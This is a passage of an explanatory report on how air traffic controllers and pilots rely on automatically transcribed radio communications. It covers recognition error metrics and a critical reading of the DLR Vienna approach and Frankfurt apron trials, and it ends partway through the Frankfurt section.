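# Controller and pilot reliance on automatically transcribed communications

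## How spoken clearances become text and filled-in commands

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart mostly by talking. Over a shared radio frequency, a controller tells a flight to descend, turn or stop short of a runway, and the pilot repeats the instruction. Since the 1970s, engineers have worked on speech recognition software that turns this radio speech into words and, in most controller tools, turns the words into structured commands. The output can reach people as a written transcript, as a value already filled in on the controller's radar display, or as a warning that the controller and pilot have misunderstood each other. It is usually right, but even in good trials a few commands in every hundred are wrong. Researchers have measured what controllers and pilots do about these errors much less carefully than they have measured the software.

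### The voice loop

A clearance is an instruction or permission that a controller gives to a flight, normally by voice. Shuo Chen and colleagues give the example of a call to American Airlines flight 726 in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (2024), a collection edited by Helmke and Ohneiser. The controller says good day and gives the flight's callsign, or radio name, "american seven twenty six", followed by two instructions, "descend three thousand feet" and "turn right heading three four zero". The pilot repeats the instructions in a readback, which might be "three thousand feet, right heading three four zero, American seven twenty-six". The controller listens, and if the altitude is wrong or the wrong flight has answered, says so at once.

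Controllers call this listening step the hearback. Pilots get roughly one readback in a hundred wrong, according to *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions* (Ohneiser, 2026). That figure is based on counts from the 1990s, but Ohneiser expects it to be roughly right still because the basic mechanics of radio work have not changed.

The spoken exchange is also the authoritative one. Doc 4444, the air traffic management procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, requires crews to read back the safety-related parts of a clearance they receive by voice. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy immediately. In the US, section 91.123 of the federal aviation regulations forbids pilots to deviate from a clearance they have received unless they get an amended one, except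 in an emergency or in response to a collision-avoidance instruction from the aircraft's own equipment. A pilot who is unsure what the clearance was must ask.

Neither rule depends on what a screen shows. If the controller said three thousand, the pilot read back three thousand and the display shows four thousand, the clearance is three thousand. Text determines the clearance only when the clearance is issued as text, as with data link, which sends typed instructions to the cockpit. Controllers use data link mainly when time is not pressing.

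After speaking a clearance, the controller enters it in the aircraft's radar label, a block of text beside the aircraft on the screen with fields for the cleared altitude, speed, heading and route. For American 726, the controller opens a menu in the label, selects 3,000 feet, and then enters the heading the same way. Tower controllers often make the equivalent entry on an electronic flight strip, the successor to the handwritten paper strip. The entry, which does not steer the aircraft, reminds the controller of the clearance, informs the colleague who takes the flight next, and provides data for any software that looks ahead for conflicts.

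Controllers also make errors when they enter commands by hand. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues report in *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication* that, in simulations of the approach to Vienna, 11% of the commands were missing or wrong in the labels when controllers worked without speech recognition. Automated labels have to beat that error rate.

### From microphone to display

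Pre-filling means the software enters the recognised command without the controller typing or clicking it. The framework that Helmke and colleagues describe was developed in HAAWAII, a European research project led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Versions of it ran in the controller trials for Vienna approach, the Frankfurt apron and remote towers.

The software must first work out when somebody is talking. This is easy if it can read the controller's push-to-talk switch. If it has only a continuous stream of sound, it must rely on pauses, which also occur mid-sentence. A short pause after "taxi" in "lufthansa one alfa taxi november november eight" can split the call into two fragments, one without a route and the other without a callsign. The software wrongly split 259 of 8,849 utterances from the Frankfurt simulations, and a later repair step rejoined 219 of them. Another component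 decides whether the controller or a pilot is speaking, which helps because pilots often abbreviate. A pilot's whole reply may be "one hundred roger", and only the controller's preceding call shows which flight is replying and whether "one hundred" is a heading or a flight level.

A speech-to-text engine then turns the sound into a string of words. General-purpose engines do badly on radio speech, so developers have to tune them on recordings from the specific airspace. *Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues, 2025) cites one open-source engine whose word error rate fell from 90% to 5% after such tuning. The engine can output words while the controller is still speaking, so a display can highlight American 726 before the instruction is complete.

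The next component turns the transcribed words into commands. It looks first for a callsign, then for keywords that mark a type of instruction, and then for the value, the unit and any condition attached to it. From the call to American 726, it should extract a greeting, a descent to 3,000 feet and a right turn to heading 340, each tied to that flight. European developers share a notation for these commands that covers more than 120 instruction types. The notation represents a landing clearance the same way whether the controller says the runway before or after "cleared to land".

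Extraction can make mistakes even when every word is transcribed correctly. When Helmke and colleagues gave it word-perfect transcripts, it got 99.1% of the commands right for controllers in the Vienna simulations, 92.3% for London controllers recorded in live operation, and 89.2% for pilots in Icelandic airspace, where the wording varies a great deal. So a better microphone or speech engine would not remove all the errors, and simulator results may overstate the system's accuracy.

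The software checks callsigns against a list of flights in the area, which it gets from surveillance data. Ohneiser gives the example of an Austrian Airlines flight, AUA452R. If the engine produces "austrian four five three romeo" and no such flight exists, the software picks the nearest match on the list, AUA452R. It can also use the list to identify the flight when the controller shortens the callsign to "four five two romeo". In the tests by Helmke and colleagues, access to the list raised the command recognition rate by more than 20 percentage points.

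The same matching can produce an error that nobody could detect from the output alone. In one recording, the controller called Lufthansa 446 and the engine produced "lufthansa four five six". The traffic list held 446 and 457, each one digit away from 456. The software chose 457 because it had linked a transmission from five seconds earlier to that flight. It then output a well-formed command for a real aircraft that had never received it.

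The software then checks whether each command is plausible. It rejects an air-pressure setting that doesn't have four digits, a radio frequency that the sector does not use, or a left turn and a right turn in the same transmission. It can also hold back any command whose plausibility score falls below a threshold set by the developers. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong values but leaves more fields empty. The controllers who took part in the research mostly asked for few errors, even if that meant more empty fields.

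Commands that pass these checks go to the display. SESAR JU's *PJ.10-W2-96 ASR TRL6 Contextual Note*, from the European Union's air traffic research partnership, describes a system that shows commands on the controller's screen and enters them there, replacing manual input. In Ohneiser's prototypes, the commands appear as coloured values in a radar label or coloured icons on a flight strip, and in one remote-tower set-up as text over the outside view. With automatic acceptance, a value becomes final if the controller does nothing, after ten seconds in the Vienna trials and immediately in the Frankfurt ones.

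### Counting the errors

Speech engineers score a transcript by its word error rate, for which Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, give the usual formula:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words the engine replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Wee and colleagues reduced the rate to 9.8% for air traffic speech with Southeast Asian accents. Ohneiser gives a general range of 1% to 20%, with the low end for clean recordings and plenty of training data.

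Suppose the engine transcribes the call to American 726 as "descend four thousand feet" and "heading three zero". Both instructions are now wrong, although one substitution and one deletion in sixteen words give a tolerable-sounding word error rate of 12.5%.

In a pilot's call to Tangier that Kasttet and colleagues discuss in Helmke and Ohneiser's collection, the engine dropped the word "um" from a ten-word transmission. The word error rate was 10%, but the message lost nothing. Differences in spelling can raise the rate far more. Chen and colleagues compare the words "cleared ILS three four" with a transcript that reads "cleared i l s three five", which has a word error rate of 100%. Three of the four errors arise only because the transcript writes ILS, the instrument landing system, as separate letters. The fourth is a wrong digit that changes the runway from 34 to 35.

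Developers of controller tools therefore count commands as well as words. Chen and colleagues define three rates:

Command recognition rate = (TP + TN) / TA

Command error rate = FP / TA

Command rejection rate = FN / TA

TA is the number of commands a human annotator finds in the speech. TP counts the commands the software extracts with every element correct. FP counts wrong outputs, either commands nobody gave or real commands with at least one element wrong. FN counts commands for which the software outputs nothing, and TN counts cases where it correctly outputs nothing.

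The garbled call to American 726 has three annotated items, counting the greeting. The greeting is recognized correctly, the altitude is wrong, and the heading is missing a digit. If the software enters a heading anyway, the recognition rate is 33% and the error rate is 67%. If a check rejects the heading, the recognition, error and rejection rates are each 33%.

A controller can see when a heading field is empty, but an altitude field wrongly filled with 4,000 feet looks just like a correct one. A format check will not catch the error either, because 4,000 feet is an ordinary altitude for an arriving flight. The command error rate is therefore more useful than the rejection rate for studying reliance, although a low rejection rate makes a tool pleasant to use.

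The error rate can exceed 100% if the software outputs enough commands that were never spoken. Every item is also weighted equally, so a correct "good day" counts as much as a correct altitude. Chen and colleagues advise developers to modify and supplement the rates before using them to judge a particular application.

### What it means to rely on the output

Most of the vocabulary here comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, whose 1997 paper *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* classified the ways people get automation wrong. They used "misuse" to mean over-reliance, which shows up as lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" was their term for under-reliance, the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they named false alarms as a common cause.

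Controllers and pilots rely on speech recognition when they act on its output, or leave it unchanged, instead of doing the work themselves. They over-rely on it when they accept the output with less checking than its actual error rate warrants. A controller who retypes commands that the software got right, or a pilot who switches off a useful warning, is under-relying on it.

Reliance should be judged against the real error rate, because accepting some entries unchecked is sensible. At an error rate of 2%, a controller who speaks 150 commands gets about three wrong entries. Missing one of the three does not by itself show carelessness. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that, for monitoring in general, one needs to know how often a sensible operator would have checked before calling an operator complacent. A trial that reports only how many errors were missed does not establish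 whether the controllers checked too rarely.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in 2010 and concluded that people overlook automation failures chiefly when other tasks compete for their attention. They found the effect in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. A controller with a full sector always has competing tasks, so there is still reason to expect trouble. They also distinguished errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the automation did not point it out.

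What counts as checking depends on the software's output. In theory, a filled-in command is the easiest to check, because the controller spoke the clearance a few seconds earlier and can compare the field with a fresh memory at a glance. But the controller has to look at the right moment, which is often just as the next pilot calls.

The person reading a transcript is usually not the person who spoke the words. A pilot who heard the clearance clearly can compare the text with what they heard, but the pilot who most wants to read the text is the one who missed half of the clearance. That pilot can reliably check it only by asking the controller to repeat the instruction.

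An operator who uses an alerting tool relies on the absence of alerts as well as on the alerts themselves. If a tool compares readbacks with clearances and flags mismatches, the controller has to decide whether each flag is genuine, which takes time if many are false alarms. The controller may also start to listen less closely when no flag appears, and can then miss a readback error that the tool has also missed. To check that an unflagged readback is correct, the controller has to do the hearback as though the tool were not there.

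Trials often measure trust, which is easier to collect data on than whether controllers check the system's output. Ohneiser's studies used the SHAPE Automation Trust Index, a questionnaire that controllers fill in after a simulation run. Ohneiser notes that the answers can be skewed towards the end of the run or its most intense stretch. A deeper problem is that the questionnaire measures an attitude, which doesn't show whether controllers checked the output. After the same run, a controller who compared every value with what she had said and found them all correct may give the system top marks, but so may one who never looked and noticed no errors.

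Researchers can measure behaviour by logging how many wrong entries appeared and how many of those the controller corrected. They can also track eye movements as a proxy for attention, though a controller can look at a label without checking it. Planting errors and recording who catches them gives the clearest answer, because the experimenter knows where each error is.

### Controller-side tools at the end of 2026

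The established uses of speech recognition on the controller's side don't involve live traffic. The oldest is training, where software that understands the trainee can take over part of the job of playing the pilots in a simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration has built such a system, CASPER, which can work by itself or suggest responses, according to FAA (2024). The simulator firm UFA sells speech recognition for controller training and is adding AI features to it, according to Halldale's *AI Voice Technology Enhances Air Traffic Simulation*. Analysts also run speech recognition on recorded radio traffic, for instance to count how often flights across the United States use particular approach procedures. Errors in these settings cost money or distort statistics, but no crew relies on the output in flight.

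Pre-filling for live traffic has moved from research towards the market. In 2024, DLR announced that the Heidelberg company EML Speech Technology would take over its speech understanding software under licence, and called the technology mature and ready for operational use. SESAR JU named the Frankfurt apron controllers, who direct aircraft on the ground around the terminals, as the first planned users. In June 2025, Ohneiser and colleagues still described the technology as "about to enter operations". These statements of readiness and intent come mostly from the people who built the system, and do not show that controllers already use pre-filled commands for live traffic.

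In the most recent announcement, on December 1, 2026, Midwest Air Traffic Control Service said it plans to adopt an AI model from the aircraft maker Archer Aviation (Ryan, 2026, *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*). Midwest is a contractor that runs more than 100 facilities in the United States and abroad. Its staff would use the model to search radio transcripts alongside surveillance data for incident investigations, quality reviews and training scenarios. The companies have not given a rollout date.

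## Vienna approach trials: label entries accepted after ten seconds

In autumn 2022, twelve controllers from Austro Control, Austria's air traffic control provider, each spent a day guiding simulated arrivals into Vienna at a DLR simulator in Braunschweig. In half of the measured runs, they entered their clearances in the radar labels by mouse; in the other half, speech recognition software pre-filled the labels. In *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*, Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023) counted the entries that were still wrong or missing after the controllers had had a chance to fix them. The count reflects the controllers' corrections but does not show how many of the software's errors they caught. Helmke and Ohneiser, two of the paper's authors, included it in their collection of twelve papers.

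### Traffic and runs

The controllers were between 25 and 44 years old and had from one to twenty years of experience. Each handled all the arrivals to runway 34 alone, a job that combines two approach positions. After a practice run, they worked four runs of 35 minutes: medium traffic of 30 arrivals an hour, heavy traffic of 42, then medium and heavy again. Some controllers had the software in the first and last runs and worked manually in the middle two, and the others did the opposite. The team wanted an even split, but one run failed and had to be repeated, so seven controllers began with the software and five without. Together the twelve worked 24 runs, or 14 hours, in each condition.

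Up to five simulation pilots in another room answered the controller's calls and steered the aircraft. Their screens also showed the software's transcript of what the controller said, which they could compare with what they had heard. A simulation pilot who missed a word could have relied on the transcript, but Ahrenhold and colleagues did not study this.

The traffic included no departures, flights passing through or light aircraft navigating by sight. There were also no emergencies, bird strikes or runway closures, so the trial cannot show what happens to label checking when something goes wrong.

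### Purple values and a ten-second limit

The label normally had three lines, which held the callsign, the altitude and speed with their cleared values, and the heading, waypoint and route. A fourth line appeared only when the controller moved the mouse over the label.

When a controller said, for example, "air serbia seven echo lima descend four thousand feet", the software extracted the command and put 4,000 feet in that flight's altitude field, in purple. At the same time, a green accept button and a yellow reject button appeared in the label's top line. The controller could click either button or pick another value from a menu in the field. If the controller did nothing for ten seconds, the system accepted the value and changed it to the same light green as every other clearance on the screen.

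Ten seconds is a short time in approach control. In the supported runs, controllers spoke 6,384 commands that belonged in a label, an average of one every eight seconds. One transmission often carries two or three commands, so transmissions were further apart than that, but a controller would still often have been speaking to the next flight before the previous flight's values turned green.

The controllers had a modest amount to correct in the software's output. The software had a command recognition rate of 92.5% and a command error rate of 2.4%, judged on callsign, command type and value. Accuracy varied with the speaker, with a word error rate of 0.7% for the best-recognised controller and 8.2% for the worst. Many of the errors were in the words that matter most. The controllers said "eight" 5,422 times, and the software dropped it, replaced it or wrongly inserted it 414 times.

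### Counting what stayed wrong

An observer sitting beside the controller could not have kept an accurate count. People who transcribe speech after hearing it once get about 4% to 11% of the words wrong, and this observer would also have had to interpret the commands and watch the labels. So the team counted by computer afterwards.

DLR staff first transcribed every controller transmission by hand and annotated its commands. They then replayed these annotations through the software that fills the labels, which produced a record of what each field should have contained at each moment. The simulator had logged every click that changed a field during the runs. A program compared the actual contents with the correct ones, and the team could rerun it whenever someone found an annotation error.

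Ahrenhold and colleagues conclude from the trial that support reduced wrong or missing entries from 11% to 4%. Those figures seem to come from their first count, whose rows add up to 736 discrepancies among 6,317 commands without support (11.7%) and 219 among 6,384 with it (3.4%).

They then revised the count, because the first one had overstated the controllers' errors in three ways. It counted a single slip twice, so a controller who said 250 knots and entered 240 had one missing value and one extra value. It required an entry of 2,600 feet, the altitude at which arrivals join the final approach, when the controller had not given that altitude as an instruction. It also required a heading entry when the controller gave the heading together with the approach clearance. Dropping this heading requirement alone removed more than 240 missing headings from the manual runs.

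The revised count follows, with the recognition rates and mouse clicks for the supported runs. "Extra" values are those that appeared in a field although nobody had spoken them.

| Field | Commands, manual | Missing / extra, manual | Commands, supported | Missing / extra, supported | Recognition rate, supported | Clicks that changed a value, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 1,950 | 58 / 11 | 1,978 | 19 / 15 | 95% | 28 |
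| Speed | 1,102 | 70 / 15 | 1,183 | 17 / 2 | 89% | 34 |
| Heading | 936 | 108 / 4 | 894 | 13 / 10 | 94% | 7 |
| Waypoint | 598 | 29 / 11 | 604 | 18 / 24 | 87% | 20 |
| Route | 301 | 90 / 11 | 289 | 22 / 1 | 88% | 7 |
| Descent rate | 63 | 13 / 2 | 64 | 6 / 0 | 74% | 11 |
| Approach clearance, frequency change | 1,367 | 13 / 12 | 1,372 | 34 / 15 | 92% | 19 |
| All | 6,317 | 380 / 65 | 6,384 | 130 / 68 | | 126 |

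(Some columns differ from their totals by one, because the team adjusted the counts slightly for the order of the runs.)

Without support, 445 entries were wrong or missing (7.0% of the commands), compared with 198 (3.1%) with support. In a 35-minute run, that is about eight uncorrected errors instead of eighteen or nineteen. The improvement is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the manual error rate is well below the 11% in the paper's conclusion.

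The improvement with the software came entirely from fewer missing entries. Extra values were about as common with the software as without it, though in the waypoint field they rose from 11 to 24. The revised count treats a wrong value as "missing" if it replaced the right one, so a speed of 240 entered for a spoken 250 counts as one missing entry. The number of extra values therefore doesn't show whether the software changed the number of wrong values, and the table doesn't distinguish empty fields from those that held a plausible wrong number.

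About two-thirds of the gain comes from headings and routes. Austro Control designed the trial so that controllers had to enter everything, but Vienna controllers do not normally enter route clearances, and Ahrenhold and colleagues say much the same of the headings that went unentered. If both fields are excluded, the error rate is about 4.6% without support and 2.9% with it. This advantage is smaller, but some of it is in important fields. Speed errors fell from 7.7% of speed commands to 1.6%, and altitude errors from 3.5% to 1.7%.

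### Why the counts give no catch rate

Knowing what share of the software's errors the controllers caught would help show whether they over-relied on it. Ahrenhold and colleagues reported that the controllers did not correct all the errors, and that controllers who entered everything by hand also left errors. The researchers gave no catch rate, though readers may be tempted to calculate one from the table.

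The software recognised 95% of the 1,978 altitude commands in the supported runs, so it missed or misrecognised about 99. The same calculation gives 130 for speed, 54 for headings, 79 for waypoints, 35 for routes, 17 for descent rates and 110 for the last group, for a total of roughly 520. Each of these errors or omissions should have either led to a correction or left a discrepancy in the label. But the controllers made only 126 clicks that changed a value, and 198 discrepancies remained, which leaves nearly 200 unaccounted for.

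These numbers do not give a real catch rate. Dividing them in different ways suggests that the controllers caught 24% of the errors (126 of 520), 39% (126 of 324) or 62% (all but 198 of 520).

Controllers repeated a command if a simulation pilot didn't answer or asked them to say it again. The software might miss the command the first time and recognise it the second, and the label would be right without a click. The click count also leaves out clicks that emptied a field, so the table does not include errors that controllers caught by deleting a wrong waypoint.

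Some shortfalls may never have reached the label. A strict recognition rate treats mistaking a right turn for a left turn as a failure, even if the label shows only the heading. The recognition rate for complete commands in the supported runs was 92.4%, which would imply about 485 shortfalls, and rounding in the table could move the total by about thirty. The rates might also pool runs differently from the other columns. However, they differ between the manual and supported runs for four of the seven groups, so the team did not simply use one set of rates for both.

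The software failed on about 8% of commands, but only 3% ended up wrong, so most of its failures did not last. Controllers cannot have fixed most of these failures by entering the right value, because their 126 clicks could account for a quarter at most. Some of the 198 remaining discrepancies may have been deliberate, since a controller who never enters routes at work could well have seen an empty route field and left it empty.

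The team could probably have answered the question with the data it had. For each command, it knew what the controller had said, how the software had interpreted it and what the label showed afterwards. Comparing the three would show how many wrong values the controllers corrected within ten seconds, how many they corrected later and how many they never corrected.

### Approach clearances on a hidden line

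One group of entries got worse with support. The controllers left 34 approach clearances and frequency changes missing when the software filled them in, against 13 when they entered them by hand. That is 2.5% of the commands in the group instead of 1.0%. The statistical test also favoured the manual runs, with a p-value of 2.9%. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if support had no effect.)

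These entries belonged in the fourth line of the label, which the controller saw only by holding the mouse over it. In a manual run, the controller had to go there to make the entry, so could hardly overlook it. In a supported run, the controller needed to go there only if the software had failed, and nothing in the visible part of the label showed that it had. Ahrenhold and colleagues attribute the result to the design of the experiment.

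This comparison is the trial's best evidence on checking, because it fits what one would expect if controllers corrected what they happened to see and did not look for the rest. However, it covers only a few dozen entries. Missing entries for the descent rate, which was in the same hidden line, fell from 13 to 6, but with only about sixty commands in each condition, that could be chance. The trial also had no condition in which the approach clearance appeared in the visible lines, so nobody can say how many of the 34 the controllers would have caught there.

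### Workload and spare attention

Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates* that controllers spent 12,700 seconds entering clearances in 14 hours of manual runs and 405 seconds in the software-supported runs. But controllers also need time to check pre-filled values, and after allowing for this, the researchers estimated the time saved at somewhat more than a third. This implies that checking took up to about 8,000 seconds, or a little over a second per command. It is unknown whether controllers spent that time looking at the labels. Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to find out in future.

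The controllers' own workload ratings also fell, but by less. They rated their workload from one to five every five minutes, and the average fell from 3.26 to 2.87 in heavy traffic but hardly changed in medium traffic. After the runs, they completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six ten-point scales, and those ratings fell by 0.4 points on average. Physical demand and effort clearly improved. Mental demand may also have improved, but the difference could be due to chance.

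Practice affected some of these ratings more than the software did. Asked how hard they had worked in medium traffic, the controllers gave an average of 5.50 after the first such run and 3.42 after the second, whichever of the two had support. To remove this effect, the team lowered every first-run answer by half the difference, 1.04 points, and raised every second-run answer by the same amount. It then tested the remaining difference between supported and manual runs with the usual formula for paired data:

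T = M√n / SD

After the correction, the average difference (M) was −0.93 and the standard deviation of the differences (SD) was 1.37 for the 12 controllers (n), which gives T = −2.35. The correction lowered the p-value from 22.6% to 1.9%. It is a reasonable way to handle practice effects if practice helped everyone about equally. But the team ran one-sided tests on dozens of questionnaire items, and some of those would have come out significant by chance.

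A more objective measure was the Stroop test, a colour-naming task. Controllers could do it on a side screen during ten minutes of each run if they had time. The screen showed the name of one colour printed in another, such as "RED" in green, and the controller had to pick the colour of the print. In heavy traffic, controllers solved an average of 19.9 without the software and 34.2 with it. In medium traffic, the average rose from 34.3 to 47.8 with the software.

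Ahrenhold and colleagues interpret this as spare capacity that a controller could use in an unexpected event. They may well be right, but a controller who stops checking the labels also has more time for colour puzzles, and the score does not show which explanation is correct. Knowing whether more errors stayed in the labels during those ten minutes would help, but the published counts are not broken down that way.

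In one questionnaire, controllers rated on a seven-point scale how much effort it took to recognise a mismatch between the available data and the traffic picture. This comes closer to measuring the work of checking. They rated it 0.6 points harder with the software in medium traffic and 0.4 points harder across both traffic levels combined. After the correction for practice, the p-values were 7.8% and 6.9%, so this is weak evidence at most. The ratings are consistent with the software sparing controllers the typing but requiring some proofreading.

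### More trust in heavier traffic

The controllers also filled in the SHAPE trust questionnaire after each run. In heavy traffic, they rated their trust in the system 1.1 points higher with speech recognition than without it, on a seven-point scale (p = 0.2%). In medium traffic, the difference was 0.5 points (p = 17%), so the trial does not establish a gain in trust.

In medium traffic, controllers found the supported system more useful and felt more confident working with it. They did not find it more reliable or accurate, and their average ratings on those two questions were very slightly lower. In heavy traffic, they rated it higher on all six questions, with the largest gain in usefulness.

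The software performed slightly worse in heavy traffic, although controllers reported trusting it more then. Its word error rate was 3.3%, compared with 2.9% in medium traffic, and it recognised a slightly smaller share of commands. Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest that controllers in medium traffic had time to explore the system and did not depend on it, while in heavy traffic there was "less time to create doubts". If they are right, controllers trusted the output more when they had less opportunity to check it. That would be worrying for a tool meant mainly to help in heavy traffic, but with twelve people and a questionnaire, the explanation is little more than a plausible guess. The controllers may simply have valued the help more when they needed it.

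### How far the safety claim goes

Ahrenhold and colleagues conclude that the software significantly improved flight safety, and Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety*, call such systems reliable enough for air traffic control operations rooms. The team bases these conclusions on its findings that the labels contained fewer errors and the controllers had more spare capacity.

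The first finding is well supported for the conditions tested. The same controllers handled the same kind of traffic in both sets of runs, the counting method did not depend on anyone's opinion, and the result held after a revision that made the manual runs look much better.

It is less clear how well the result carries over to Vienna. The manual runs required controllers to make more entries than their job does, on an unfamiliar interface. They complained that it took too many clicks and had no tool for measuring distances. Extra clicks would hardly burden someone who makes 126, but the controllers made more than 5,000 in the manual runs. Some also said that the heavy scenario had more traffic than they were used to handling alone. All of this makes manual entry look worse than it would if they were using their own equipment and working as they usually do. However, Ahrenhold and colleagues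 want control centres to have every clearance in digital form, and for that purpose a baseline in which controllers enter every clearance is the right one.

DLR also built the speech recognition system, designed the measurements and analysed the results. There is no sign that this distorted the counts, and the team published the results for the group of entries that got worse. But the team's choices limited what the trial could find, because it planted no errors for the controllers to catch and gave each of them the software for little more than an hour of measured work. That is too short to show whether controllers check less once the software has been right for weeks.

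Ahrenhold and colleagues write that, despite the errors that remained, other safeguards, such as conflict alerts and monitors that compare an aircraft's path with its clearance, "would prevent any critical safety event". The trial did not test this, and a monitor that takes the cleared altitude from the label would check the aircraft against the wrong altitude if the entry were wrong.

Some controllers said that incorrect entries added to their workload, especially when the software had attached a command to the wrong flight. Such errors were rare, with a callsign error rate of about 0.5% in the supported runs, but they are the hardest to spot because the wrong entry appears in a label that the controller has no reason to look at.

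### From automatic rejection to automatic acceptance

The ten-second rule grew out of earlier work on the approach to Düsseldorf. The first version of that system did not require controllers to check anything. In *Air Traffic Controller Support by Speech Recognition*, Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues report that it passed recognised commands to an arrival manager, a program that proposes a landing sequence. Without speech recognition, the program had to infer a controller's intentions from the radar tracks, which could take 30 seconds or more. Displaying the commands to the controller was optional. The program checked the commands against the aircraft's movements. If a flight had not completed a 30-degree turn after about 40 seconds, the program dropped the command.

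Pre-filled labels came next, which raised the question of what to do when a controller ignores a value. Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing ATM Efficiency with Assistant Based Speech Recognition*, tried two rules in 2015. In the preparatory trials, the system discarded a recognised command if the controller did not confirm it within 20 seconds. Most of the controllers asked for the opposite because the software was so rarely wrong, so in the main trials the system accepted the command after 20 seconds without a response. The controllers thought confirming hundreds of correct values was a poor use of their time, which is sensible at a low error rate. But the main trials did not compare the two rules side by side, so the change rests on the controllers' preference and not on a count of the errors that each rule let through.

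Eight controllers, four German and four Austrian, took part in the main trials. When they handled the whole approach, the share of commands missing from the labels fell from 12.1% with the mouse alone to 4.9% with speech recognition. When they handled only the final approach, in much denser traffic, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

Two controllers account for much of the larger drop. Working by mouse on the whole approach, they left 26% and 23% of their commands out of the labels, while nobody else left out more than about 10%. Without those two, the averages are roughly 8% and 5%. On the final approach, three of the eight controllers had more missing entries with the software than without it. The measure covered only commands that never made it into a label, with no separate count of wrong values that the system had accepted by default.

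The workload results were similar to those later found in Vienna. Time spent clicking fell from about 30% of the run to 10%, and the controllers completed a card-sorting task roughly twice as fast. The Düsseldorf scenario for the whole approach also included an emergency flight and a five-minute runway closure, which the Vienna trial left out. However, the published label figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether checking got worse during these events.

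In the 2019 study *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance*, Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues connected a commercial speech engine from Nuance to a Thales radar display and tested it with four controllers from Prague and two from Vienna. The engine used a standard British English language pack, which nobody had tuned to Czech or Austrian accents. Recognition was poor, ranging from 31% to 82% of commands depending on the controller. Checking the output against the commands that the software predicted for the current traffic cut the error rate from 14.7–22.6% to 4.8–6.6%, still about twice the team's limit of 2.5%.

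Controllers did not have to confirm correct values but were instructed to correct wrong ones. Even in medium traffic, this took up too much of their capacity. The display was also slow because the engine started processing only after the controller released the microphone button. Controllers often assumed that the engine had missed a command and started to enter it by hand, and the recognised values appeared while they were doing so.

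The study missed most of its goals for recognition, speed and safety, and the controllers did not find the system acceptable. Yet it met its goal for trust with both groups. A system can evidently get an "acceptable" trust score without working well, which is a reason to be cautious about the trust scores from Vienna too.

Kleinert and colleagues also ranked the errors by how much trouble they caused, and concluded that failing to recognize a command is better than recognizing it wrongly. The mildest error was no output at all, which left the controller to make the entry as before. Highlighting the wrong aircraft without entering anything was slightly worse, but only distracted the controller. A wrong value was worse than that, because the controller had to notice it before correcting it. A wrong type of command, such as a heading of 200 when the controller had said 200 knots, was worse again,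 because the controller had to delete one entry and make another. The worst error was entering a command in the wrong aircraft's label. The controller had to remove it, find the right aircraft and enter the command again, and might never notice the error.

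## Frankfurt apron trials: recognised commands carried out at once

In the Vienna trials, a controller had ten seconds to reject a recognised value. In summer 2022, apron controllers at Frankfurt Airport, who guide aircraft between the parking stands and the taxiways, tried a version with no waiting time. Once the software had recognised a command and checked that it was plausible, the new taxi route or clearance took effect in the controller's system immediately. Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, describe the trial and the failure analysis that led them to drop the confirmation step they had planned. They don't report planting any errors or counting the errors that controllers caught, but they saw controllers leave errors uncorrected and had a good explanation for it.

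### From a radio call to a taxi route

DLR supplied the speech recognition software, and the German company ATRiCS supplied the surface guidance system, which tracks aircraft on the ground and displays their routes and clearances. Fraport, the airport's operator, provided the controllers and its training simulator. According to *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), Fraport's controllers would soon have to enter every radio instruction into such a system. European rules require complex airports to have systems that monitor clearances, and these systems can only monitor clearances that someone has entered.

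A controller might tell Lufthansa 422 to let an oncoming Air France A321 pass, then taxi along N8 and L and stop before L6. Even if the speech engine wrote "four to two" and "air frans", the software would still extract the right commands. The guidance system then identifies the A321 and puts a give-way symbol between the two aircraft. It also draws the route, adds a stop symbol at L6 and highlights the symbol for Lufthansa 422. If any of this is wrong, the controller has to correct it by hand.

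The system discarded commands that did not fit the traffic, such as an instruction sending an arriving flight to a runway, and displayed a message. It could not distinguish recognition errors from controllers' slips of the tongue, so the message might also alert controllers to their own mistakes. However, the check would not catch a wrong parking stand if the flight could plausibly have taxied there.

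At first, the team listed every recognised command in a table on the screen. Controllers found the table distracting, so the team removed it from their workstations and showed the results as changes on the airport map, mostly in the same form as manual entries. The system displayed a notice if the software recognised no commands in a call, but if it recognised two out of three, the controller had to spot that the third was missing.

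### Live and offline recognition

Fourteen controllers took part over five days, one of them twice. Three worked each day, at the East, Centre and West positions, and each had a simulation pilot to talk to. After a training run, they worked six half-hour runs, three with speech recognition and three with manual entry. Each run had 106 aircraft, as many as Frankfurt handled in an hour at its 2019 peak. The extra traffic made up for the towing and other side jobs that the simulator left out.

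| Measure | Live | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Command recognition rate | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Command error rate | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Command rejection rate | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Callsigns recognised | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| Wrong callsigns | 2.3% | 1.3% |

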